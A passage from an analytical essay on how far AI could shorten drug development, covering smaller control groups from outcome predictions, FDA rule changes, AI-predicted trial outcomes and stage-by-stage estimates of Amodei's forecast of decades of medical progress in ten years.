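- σ² is the variance of the outcome between patients.
- r is the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes.
- n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of treated and control patients.

Suppose an Alzheimer's trial would normally need 400 patients in each group. If r is 0.4, then 1 − r² is 0.84, and the trial can reach the same precision with 400 treated patients and 290 controls. If r is 0.7, it needs only 137 controls.

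Actual correlations have been closer to the lower figure. Researchers from AbbVie and Unlearn, a company that sells such predictions, reanalysed an Alzheimer's trial and found correlations of 0.30 to 0.39, enough to shrink the control group by 17% to 26%. In the example with 290 controls, a trial that enrols 40 patients a month would finish recruiting less than three months sooner, and patients would still need the same follow-up. With fewer controls, researchers would also find it harder to tell side effects from ordinary illness.

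The European regulator endorsed Unlearn's method in 2022. The method is fairly safe because the trial keeps a randomised control group, so a poor model may bring no benefit but does not bias the result. Replacing the control group with predictions would be much riskier, as trials of litifilimab suggest. Litifilimab is Biogen's experimental drug for lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body. *Litifilimab Meets Primary End Point in CLE, Misses in SLE* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the drug failed in two phase 3 trials of the form of lupus that affects the whole body. More patients on placebo had improved than in an earlier trial. A model trained on the earlier patients would probably have underestimated how well people do without litifilimab, so the drug might have appeared to work.

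### The FDA's changes to its rules

AI can help a company follow the rules, but people set them. Much of the avoidable delay in getting bone density qualified came from how people set the rules. Since late 2025, US health officials have proposed or begun several changes.

| Change | State | Delay it could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time trials | Two test cases; wider pilot planned | Analysis, and pauses between phases |
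| One main trial instead of two | Revised draft guidance | Rules, though it mainly saves money and patients |
| Plausible mechanism route | Draft guidance | Rules for treatments made for one or a few patients |
| Faster permission for first human trials | Pilot applications closed on 30 October | Rules and paperwork before phase 1 |
| Shared trials of several drugs or diseases | Revised draft guidance | Running the trial |
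| SURPASS | Five-year programme launched on 30 September | Analysis, running the trial, and pauses between phases |

In February 2026 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, and his colleague Vinay Prasad wrote that one main trial, with supporting evidence, would become the default for approval. The FDA says more cautiously that its revised draft guidance clarifies when a company may be able to rely on one trial. Nearly half of new approvals from 2015 to 2017 already relied on one.

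The change will often save little time, because companies can run their two trials side by side. Biogen's lupus trials had identical designs and reported on the same day. Dropping one would have freed about 550 patients for other research, but the remaining trial would still have followed each patient for 52 weeks. Relying on one trial also raises a useless drug's chance of passing from about 1 in 1,600 to about 1 in 40.

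The plausible mechanism route could save much more time, but for far fewer patients. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene-editing therapy designed for his mutation. They had it ready about six months after his diagnosis, and he could soon eat more protein and take less medicine. Nobody could run a conventional trial of a treatment made for one child. Under the FDA's proposal, a developer would instead show that the therapy corrects a known genetic fault and that patients do better than they would in the usual course of the disease. AI could help design many such therapies, so this route supports Amodei's forecast of cures for most genetic diseases more than his forecast for heart disease or dementia.

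*FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research* (Wu, 2026) describes a pilot, dated 15 September, that pairs companies with research institutions to get faster permission for early trials. The FDA will review each part of an application as it arrives, while hospitals prepare to enrol patients. The agency also says companies could save 6 to 12 months before phase 1 by no longer submitting manufacturing data it doesn't need at that stage.

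Shared trials need fewer patients because they compare several drugs with the same control group. Testing four drugs in separate trials with 300 patients in each group would take 2,400 people, whereas a shared trial would take 1,500. Sharing a control group would help if AI produced many drugs for the same disease.

SURPASS is the most ambitious of these projects. ARPA-H, a health agency, will pay teams to run trials without separate phases, analyse data as they arrive, and automate routine work. The project's manager, Daria Fedyukina, sees no reason not to aim for a tenth of the cost and half the time or less, though she also said the savings were hard to quantify (Owens, 2026, *HHS launches project to speed up clinical trials*). Halving the average ten and a half years would leave just over five. Follow-up took 4.7 years in HORIZON, which tested pelacarsen, so a similar drug would have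 about six months for everything else.

Even with good rules, the FDA needs people to apply them. At a public meeting in February, Richard Pazdur, a former head of the FDA's cancer centre, raised concerns about staff losses and political influence at the agency, according to Friends of Cancer Research. He argued that the FDA should aim for efficiency and called speed alone a "very sophomoric aim".

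### Searching pooled trials for better markers

AI could shorten the wait for outcomes by finding better surrogates. Researchers would pool patients' blood tests, scans and later outcomes from finished trials. A model would then search for a combination of early changes that predicts a treatment's benefit better than any single marker.

A simple example is iBox, a score developed with ordinary statistics that predicts whether a transplanted kidney will fail in the following years. It combines kidney filtration, protein in the urine, antibodies against the donor organ and biopsy results. The European regulator accepted it in 2022, but only as a secondary endpoint.

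AI can also measure features of a scan that a radiologist can't easily quantify. Friends of Cancer Research cites a digestive-tract cancer in which successful treatment can change a tumour's internal texture without shrinking it. But Lauren Brady of the drug company Genmab questioned whether a model validated in lung cancer would be accurate in pancreatic cancer.

The number of finished trials limits this approach, because each trial supplies only one data point. If researchers fit a formula combining 15 markers unrelated to the outcome to 20 trials, its R² will still average 0.79 (15 divided by 19), almost the 0.8 that the myeloma researchers required of their marker. AI could propose thousands of markers, which would make such false matches more likely. Researchers can guard against them by fitting the formula to some trials and testing it on others, but that requires more trials.

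Companies also have a reason not to collect the necessary data. Michael Montalto of Amgen told the February meeting that companies hesitate to include exploratory markers in their main trials because a poor result might count against the drug. AI can analyse pooled data quickly, but that was probably already the quickest part of the bone density project.

### Simulating a whole trial

A more ambitious idea is to predict a trial's result before anyone runs it. Software creates virtual patients who fit the trial's entry criteria, models how the drug would affect them, and compares the outcomes. BioinvestGPT, a start-up in Copenhagen, sent Reuters its predictions for several prominent trials in July 2026. By early October, six of the trials had results, and the company had predicted five correctly, according to *AI companies run virtual human drug trials* (Beasley, 2026). The table also includes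 litifilimab, whose results came in December.

| Treatment | Prediction | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Del-desiran, for a rare muscular dystrophy | No significant benefit | Yes |
| Intismeran, for melanoma | Success | Yes |
| Wainua, for heart disease | Weak benefit | Yes |
| Ziltivekimab, for heart disease | Failure | Yes |
| Vaxcyte's pneumococcal vaccine | Success | Yes |
| Pelacarsen, for heart disease | Success | No |
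| Litifilimab, for lupus throughout the body | Failure | Yes |

Some of these predictions were impressive, such as the one for del-desiran. Novartis's chief executive had expected the drug to earn $5 billion a year at its peak, and the company's shares fell 11% when the trial failed. Litifilimab was easier to predict. Before the results, Biogen's Diana Gallagher pointed out that regulators had approved only two biologic drugs for lupus, so a model trained on past trials might tend to predict failure.

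Five correct predictions out of six are consistent with a true accuracy from 36% to nearly 100%. Someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about 11% of the time. If Wainua's weak result counts as a failure, four of the six trials failed, so predicting failure every time would have been right four times. With litifilimab included, BioinvestGPT was right six times out of seven, and always predicting failure would have been right five times. BioinvestGPT has also made many other predictions, and a company that chooses which ones to share may choose those it is surest of.

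Insilico has tried something similar on a larger scale. It began posting dated predictions for phase 2 trials in 2016, and in 2023 it reported that 79% of its predictions for trials with results had been right. But about 71% of drugs fail in phase 2, so always predicting failure would be nearly as accurate in a typical sample. Tests on trials whose results are already known are even less convincing, because the model's training data may have included those results.

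A fair test would follow a few rules:

- It would cover every phase 3 trial due to report in a set period, or a random sample of them.
- The company would publish a probability of success for each trial in advance, based on the trial's main endpoint.
- Several trials of one drug for one disease would count as a single case.
- Researchers would compare the predictions with those of experts and investors, and with the average success rate.
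- They would report drugs with new mechanisms separately.

About 58% of drugs pass phase 3, so always predicting success would be right about 58% of the time. A test with roughly 60 drugs could reliably distinguish a model that was right 75% of the time from that baseline. Enough phase 3 results come out each year to run the test quickly.

Even a moderately accurate model would help companies choose which drugs to test. Suppose 10 of every 100 drugs entering phase 1 work, and a model correctly classifies 85% of the drugs that work and 85% of those that don't. It would select about 22 drugs, of which 8 or 9 would work. Companies could run far fewer trials for nearly the same number of successes. But if regulators approved all 22 without trials, about three in five would not work.

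Francisco Beca, of the simulation company QuantHealth, asks whether it is still ethical to put patients in a trial that will probably fail. The question is reasonable, but a drug predicted to fail in one disease may still work in another. Biogen announced litifilimab's failure in the two larger trials on the same day as its success in a trial of 455 patients with lupus of the skin. BioinvestGPT also predicts that zasocitinib, the psoriasis pill, will fail in phase 2 trials in Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis. Results are expected by the end of the year. Takeda's research chief, Andy Plump, disagrees with the forecast and doubts that AI is close to making definitive predictions.

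### Could a model replace the wait for outcomes?

If AI could model human biology well enough, researchers might not need to observe outcomes for each new drug. A drug prevents or causes strokes through physical processes in the body, so an accurate model of those processes could predict the final result, including harms that a single marker would miss. Regulators already accept predictions in narrow cases. They approve most generic pills because the drug reaches the same levels in the blood as the original, without requiring another trial that counts strokes or deaths.

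AlphaFold is an encouraging precedent. It proved accurate in a contest where entrants predicted the shapes of proteins before the organisers revealed the answers, and biologists now often use its predictions in place of slow experiments. People could come to trust a model of human patients in the same way, without waiting for new trials to run from start to finish. HORIZON began in 2019, but BioinvestGPT could test its model against the result by making a prediction in July 2026. A much better model built in 2028 could make predictions for every trial due to report over the next two years, including trials that had already run for most of a decade.

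This is the best argument that AI could get around the bottleneck, and nobody can rule that out. But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had already worked out, whereas only a few thousand drugs have reached the market. Many of those drugs have similar mechanisms, and companies keep much of the patient data private. Teslo points out that more data would have to come from new trials.

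A model must also extrapolate when a drug works in a new way. Pelacarsen was such a drug, and it was the only one BioinvestGPT got wrong. BioinvestGPT's co-founder, Bragi Lovetrue, said "we got the mechanism wrong" because the model had left out inherited differences in the particle's size. He may be right, but he gave this explanation after seeing the result. The company did better with ziltivekimab, which also has a fairly new mechanism, though an earlier trial of a related drug offered some guidance.

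The disagreement is ultimately about how much a model can learn about outcomes from other sources, such as small early trials, human tissue, genetics and medical records. A more capable AI would probably learn more from them than researchers can today. Comparing its predictions with the results of trials that are about to report would show how much more, but few trials of drugs with new mechanisms for slowly progressing diseases finish each year. If ten finished each year, collecting results for 60 such drugs would take six years.

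Regulators could give a model's predictions some weight before then. Tobolowsky and Valentine note that the FDA has been encouraging Bayesian statistics, which let researchers combine earlier evidence with a trial's own results. If a model had predicted the effects of similar drugs well, its prediction for a new drug could count as part of that earlier evidence, and the trial could be smaller.

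## Calculating a range for the forecast

If a model's predictions let a trial enrol fewer patients, the drug might be ready a year sooner. How much that matters depends on how long the other stages of development take. The stages mostly follow one another, so the total time is roughly their sum, and speeding up one stage can't save more time than that stage takes.

### Adding up the stages

Suppose a drug takes 12 years, with four before trials, seven in trials and one in review. These round numbers are close to OpenAI's figures of 12 to 15 years for the whole path and an average of 7.5 years for trials in 2014–2018, up from 6.9 in 2008–2013.

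| What AI speeds up | Before trials | Trials | Review | Total years | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 7 | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Early work and review | 0.4 | 7 | 0.25 | 7.65 | 1.6 times |
| The same, with trials halved | 0.4 | 3.5 | 0.25 | 4.15 | 2.9 times |
| Enough for a tenfold gain | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 10 times |

Doing the early work ten times faster and the review four times faster would make the whole path only 1.6 times faster. With those speedups, a tenfold gain would require all three trial phases to fit into less than seven months. Making the early work and review instant would raise the overall speedup only to 1.7, because the seven years of trials would remain. The slower industry averages, which add up to 16 years, give almost the same ratios.

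Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, applied the same reasoning to laboratory research:

total time = (compressible time ÷ speed-up) + fixed time

Their example is a three-year project with 24 months of desk work and 12 months of experiments, three of which are unavoidable waiting, such as for cells to grow. If AI made the desk work 100 times faster and the other nine months of laboratory work 25 times faster, the project would take 3.6 months, a tenth of the original time. They estimate that today's AI doubles the speed of both, which would cut the project to 19.5 months.

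Fixed waiting takes up 8% of that project, while trials take up 58% of the 12-year drug path. Amodei could therefore be right that AI will speed up discovery tenfold and still be too optimistic about how soon treatments follow. The laboratory figures may also be too high, since seven of the eight senior researchers whom Hebenstreit and colleagues consulted thought the 25-fold speed-up overestimated what AI could do for experiments.

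The estimate of 0.4 years before trials is also optimistic. That is about 21 weeks, while animal and safety tests alone now take a year on average. McCarty writes in *Levers for Biological Progress* that human cells divide about once a day and that putting new DNA into cells takes up to a week. If the early work took 1.5 years instead, the gain would fall from 1.6 times to 1.4 times, or from 2.9 times to 2.3 times with the length of trials halved.

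### Testing many drugs at once

Even if each drug still takes years, companies can develop many side by side. Suppose powerful AI arrives on the first day of a ten-year window, and from that day companies start enough projects to produce ten times as many successful drugs as they do now. TIME puts FDA approvals at around 50 a year, so the new projects would eventually yield around 500 a year. Meanwhile, drugs already in development would keep arriving at the old rate.

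| Year | Approvals if a drug takes 12 years | 7.65 years | 4.15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 50 a year | 50 a year | 50 a year |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 475 |
| 6 and 7 | 50 a year | 50 a year | 550 a year |
| 8 | 50 | 225 | 550 |
| 9 and 10 | 50 a year | 550 a year | 550 a year |
| Ten-year total | 500 | 1,675 | 3,425 |

On the 7.65-year path, approvals stay flat for seven years and then rise sharply, with two thirds of the total coming in the last two years. Anyone who checked in year seven would therefore conclude that the forecast had failed.

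If trials also take half as long, the decade brings 3,425 drugs. At 50 a year, that is 69 years' worth, well inside Amodei's range of 50 to 100, even though each drug arrives only 2.9 times faster. This is a strong point in his favour. A simple formula gives the total for other assumptions:

years' worth of treatments = 10 + k(10 − L)

- The first 10 covers drugs already in development.
- k is the number of successful drugs that companies start each year, as a multiple of today's.
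- L is the latency, in years. If L is more than 10, the new projects add nothing.

Amodei assumes a tenfold rate of discovery and about one year per drug. If discoveries turn into treatments at the same rate, k is 10 and L is 1, which gives 100 years' worth of progress in ten years and 45 in five. His range follows almost exactly from his assumptions, and the dispute is about whether they are realistic.

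About one in ten drugs that enter trials now succeeds, so a tenfold output would require every drug to succeed, ten times as many trials, or a mixture, such as a 30% success rate and a little over three times as many trials. People in the industry expect much less. Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) cites survey data suggesting that the number of development programmes could grow by more than 10% in three to five years, and reports that sceptics think the failure rate could stay near 90%. In Wing's *Healthcare’s 2026 Inflection Point*, a survey of executives at an investor's event, the median forecast was 52% more approvals a year in ten years' time. If approvals climbed steadily to that level, the decade would bring about 13 years' worth at today's rate.

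### Four groups of disease

Trial length depends heavily on the endpoint, so a single average hides most of the important variation. The estimate below uses four groups of diseases, each with a low, middle and high case.

In the low case, AI cuts the four years before trials to two and a half, in line with the smallest saving that Insilico's figures suggest, and leaves trials and review as they are. In the middle case, the early work takes one year and the review six months. In the high case, they take 0.4 years and three months, drugs have large effects, recruitment is quick, and regulators ask for no more follow-up than they must. The trial lengths are judgments, based on these examples:

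- **Quick clinical endpoint**, such as clear skin or recovery from an infection. Trials take five years today, three in the middle case and one in the high case. One year is realistic only for short treatments or rapidly fatal diseases.
- **Validated surrogate**, such as blood pressure. Trials take six years today, three and a half in the middle case and two in the high case. Two years allow time to find a dose, recruit patients and treat some of them for a year.
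- **Reasonably likely surrogate**, such as residual disease in myeloma. Trials take nine years today, six in the middle case and three and a half in the high case, counting the confirmatory trial. The middle case has three years of trials before early approval and three more to confirm the benefit, close to the median for cancer drugs.
- **No accepted surrogate**, as in aging. Trials take 11 years today, eight in the middle case and five in the high case. HORIZON, the lipoprotein(a) trial, took nearly seven years by itself, and smaller trials came before it.

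The table shows the total time from idea to proven treatment and how many rounds fit into ten years. A round consists of designing a drug, testing it and learning whether it helps patients. Each new round can start once the previous round's trial results are in, but the last round's drug must also get through review before the ten years end.

| Endpoint | Today | Low case | Middle case | High case |
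|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick clinical endpoint | 10 years | 8.5 years, 1 round | 4.5 years, 2 rounds | 1.7 years, 6 rounds |
| Validated surrogate | 11 years | 9.5 years, 1 round | 5 years, 2 rounds | 2.7 years, 4 rounds |
| Reasonably likely surrogate | 14 years | 12.5 years, none | 7.5 years, 1 round | 4.2 years, 2 rounds |
| No accepted surrogate | 16 years | 14.5 years, none | 9.5 years, 1 round | 5.7 years, 1 round |

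Each drug arrives 1.1 to 1.2 times faster in the low case, 1.7 to 2.2 times in the middle case and 2.8 to 6.1 times in the high case. If every treatment had to build on the one before, ten years would bring between 11 and 61 years of progress at today's pace. Progress would exceed 50 years only for diseases with quick endpoints in the high case.

Parallel projects raise the totals. The next table applies the earlier formula to three levels of output. The low case assumes 1.5 times today's output, which is roughly what the executives in Wing's survey expect. The middle case assumes three times today's output, which is a guess. The high case uses Amodei's figure of ten times.

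| Endpoint | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick clinical endpoint | 12 years' worth | 27 | 94 |
| Validated surrogate | 11 | 25 | 84 |
| Reasonably likely surrogate | 10 | 18 | 69 |
| No accepted surrogate | 10 | 12 | 54 |

Every group reaches 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in the high case, and none comes close in the middle case. The high case assumes abundant successful drugs, fast trials and fast regulators, all from the first day. Building up to those conditions would take time, which would lower the totals.

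These totals also weight every treatment equally, so a cure for dementia counts the same as another psoriasis pill. The count would therefore understate progress if AI produced much better drugs than today's, and overstate it if companies used AI to make a hundred similar drugs for the same few targets.

### When the surrogate misleads

For the third group, a forecaster who counts early approvals will get a much higher number than one who waits for proof. Suppose AI enables companies to win 100 early approvals a year for cancer drugs, starting as soon as the middle case allows. The first approvals would come after four and a half years, and the first confirmatory results would be in and reviewed after seven and a half. By the end of the decade there would be 550 early approvals, but only 250 of the drugs would have completed confirmatory testing and review.

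At the 43% success rate from the accelerated approval record, about 108 of the 250 drugs would have a proven benefit, with a range of 75 to 145 because that rate is uncertain. The headline count of 550 would be about five times the number proven.

A misleading marker can also waste later rounds. In the middle case, researchers who trust the marker can start designing a second drug after four years, before the confirmatory trial ends. If that trial shows in year seven that the original drug doesn't help, they have spent three years building on a mistake and have too little time left to show that a different treatment works. In the high case, they would find out just before the end of year four and could still complete one more full attempt.

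### How many tries are enough?

Amodei says that developing a drug will take "some but not too much iteration", or "a few tries". If that means three or more rounds, researchers get that many only for diseases with quick endpoints or validated surrogates, and only in the high case. In the middle case, they get two rounds for those diseases and one for the rest.

Failed attempts often end sooner than assumed in the table. If a drug proves toxic in phase 1, or clearly has no effect in phase 2, researchers learn from it within a year or two and can then try again. This helps least where there is no good marker, because a small early trial may not show whether the drug is working.

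Researchers can also test several drugs at once. If each drug has a 10% chance of success, independent of the others, testing ten gives a 65% chance of at least one success, and testing 22 gives a 90% chance. For a disease where each attempt takes ten years, this could be the only way to make several attempts within the decade.

Drugs for the same disease often fail for the same reason. If ten drugs all target a protein that turns out not to matter, testing them at the same time teaches researchers little more than testing one. AI could help by proposing drugs that rely on different explanations of the disease, but it would still have to choose all ten before seeing how any of them affected patients.

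For aging, even one successful try would not settle Amodei's prediction of a doubled human lifespan. He concedes in a footnote that people might achieve this within the forecast period without being able to tell. A trial might show in five years that a drug reduces deaths among 70-year-olds, but the people treated would not yet have had time to reach 150.

### Which assumption matters most

The most important assumption differs between groups of diseases. For those with quick endpoints, it is how many good drugs AI can supply and companies can afford to test. The middle case gives 27 years' worth of treatments for these diseases. Raising output from three times today's level to ten times would increase that to 65, while cutting trials from three years to one would increase it only to 33. Speeding up the early work and review to the high-case figures would increase it to 29.

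For diseases without an accepted surrogate, time in trials matters more. The middle case gives 12 years' worth of progress. Tenfold output would raise that only to 15, because nearly all the new drugs would finish trials after the window closed. Shortening trials from eight years to five would raise it to 21.

A validated surrogate would help these diseases more than either change. If researchers had one from the first day, the middle-case figure would rise from 12 to 25. But validating a new marker would take six and a half years on the fastest schedule. A drug started then would need another five years in the middle case and miss the deadline. Companies could save some of that time by developing the drug while others validated the marker, but most of the benefit would still come after the decade ended.

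If many finished trials have already measured the marker, validating it could take three or four years, which would leave time for a drug to complete the five-year path. Pooling old trial data is therefore one of the few ways to shorten the wait for patients within the decade without relying on better AI.

### What other forecasters expect

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, similarly concludes that drugs approved by 2030 are already in development and that, under current rules, AI's contributions are unlikely to reach the market by then. Quartz's *Optimism for AI-powered drug discovery is rising* quotes a more hopeful prediction from Diogo Rau, an Eli Lilly executive, that an AI-discovered drug could reach the market by 2030. The FDA is due to decide on zasocitinib in March, and approval could prove Rau right, depending on whether people count it as an AI drug.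 A project started today would finish in early 2031 on the 4.15-year path and in 2034 on the 7.65-year path.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts called LEAP, along with superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert expected AI-discovered drugs to account for 5% of sales of recently approved US drugs in 2030 and 25% in 2040. Superforecasters expected 45% in 2040. These forecasts aren't a direct test of Amodei's, because AI could discover every new drug without increasing the number of drugs or getting them to patients sooner.

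*Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, a later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, covered health itself. The median expert expects US life expectancy to rise from 79 years now to 95 in 2100 if AI progress is rapid, and to 85 if it is slow. That is a large effect, but far short of a doubling to 150. The lag in mortality data can't explain the whole difference, because a treatment that doubled lifespans in the 2030s would have had more than 60 years to affect the death rate by 2100.

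The same experts expect deaths from tuberculosis, HIV and malaria to fall from 2.5 million in 2023 to 500,000 in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly, or to 1.65 million if it progresses slowly. Many of them thought that poverty and weak health systems, more than a lack of new treatments, keep those deaths high. A count of proven treatments doesn't measure whether they reach patients, so even the high case doesn't guarantee a matching improvement in health.

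These experts have underestimated AI before. In 2025 they gave it a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2027. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them in September 2026, as Live Science reported. That is a good reason to expect faster progress in drug design than the panel does, but a weaker reason to expect shorter trials, because trials have to wait to see whether patients fall ill and checking a proof involves no such wait.

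### Money follows short trials

The estimate so far assumes that output rises equally in all four groups. It probably won't, because companies prefer projects that finish quickly. The best evidence for this preference is *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015), which found that surrogates drew more research to blood cancers.

Two prostate cancer trials reported in 2011 illustrate the problem. One, paid for by a private company, tested a drug for cancer that had spread. It followed patients for a median of about 13 months and took three years in all. The other, paid for by the US government's National Cancer Institute, tested a treatment for cancer still confined to the prostate. It followed patients for a median of nine years and took 18 years. A company that filed a 20-year patent at the start of an 18-year trial would have only two years of patent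 protection left when the trial ended.

The pattern holds across cancer research. Budish and colleagues found more than 17,000 trials for cancers that had returned after treatment, but only about 500 aimed at preventing cancer. All six drugs that regulators had approved for prevention relied on a surrogate endpoint or on mostly publicly funded trials.

Blood cancers could have attracted more research because they are easier to treat. To check, Budish and colleagues looked at cancers that kill quickly, where a surrogate saves little time, and found similar numbers of trials for blood cancers and solid tumours. Blood cancers had more trials only among cancers that patients survive for longer, as would be expected if the length of trials caused the difference. They estimate that if the waits for other cancers had been as short as those for blood cancers, Americans diagnosed in 2003 would have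 gained about 890,000 years of life.

The estimate that each year saved raises investment by 7% to 23% allows a rough adjustment to the forecast. In the middle case, AI shortens the path for diseases with quick endpoints by five and a half years. If the effect compounds, investment in those diseases would grow to between 1.5 and 3.1 times its present level. That makes a threefold rise in output more plausible, although the calculation extrapolates far from past cancer research, the source of the estimate.

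In the middle case, the path for diseases without a surrogate is four and a half years longer than for diseases with a validated one. By the same calculation, they would attract only about 40% to 75% as much investment, other things being equal. Teslo likewise expects money to flow towards diseases with quick endpoints if AI improves drugs while trials stay slow. The lost investment would barely change the ten-year total for aging, since few aging drugs would finish in time anyway, but it would reduce the number of treatments that arrive in the following decade.
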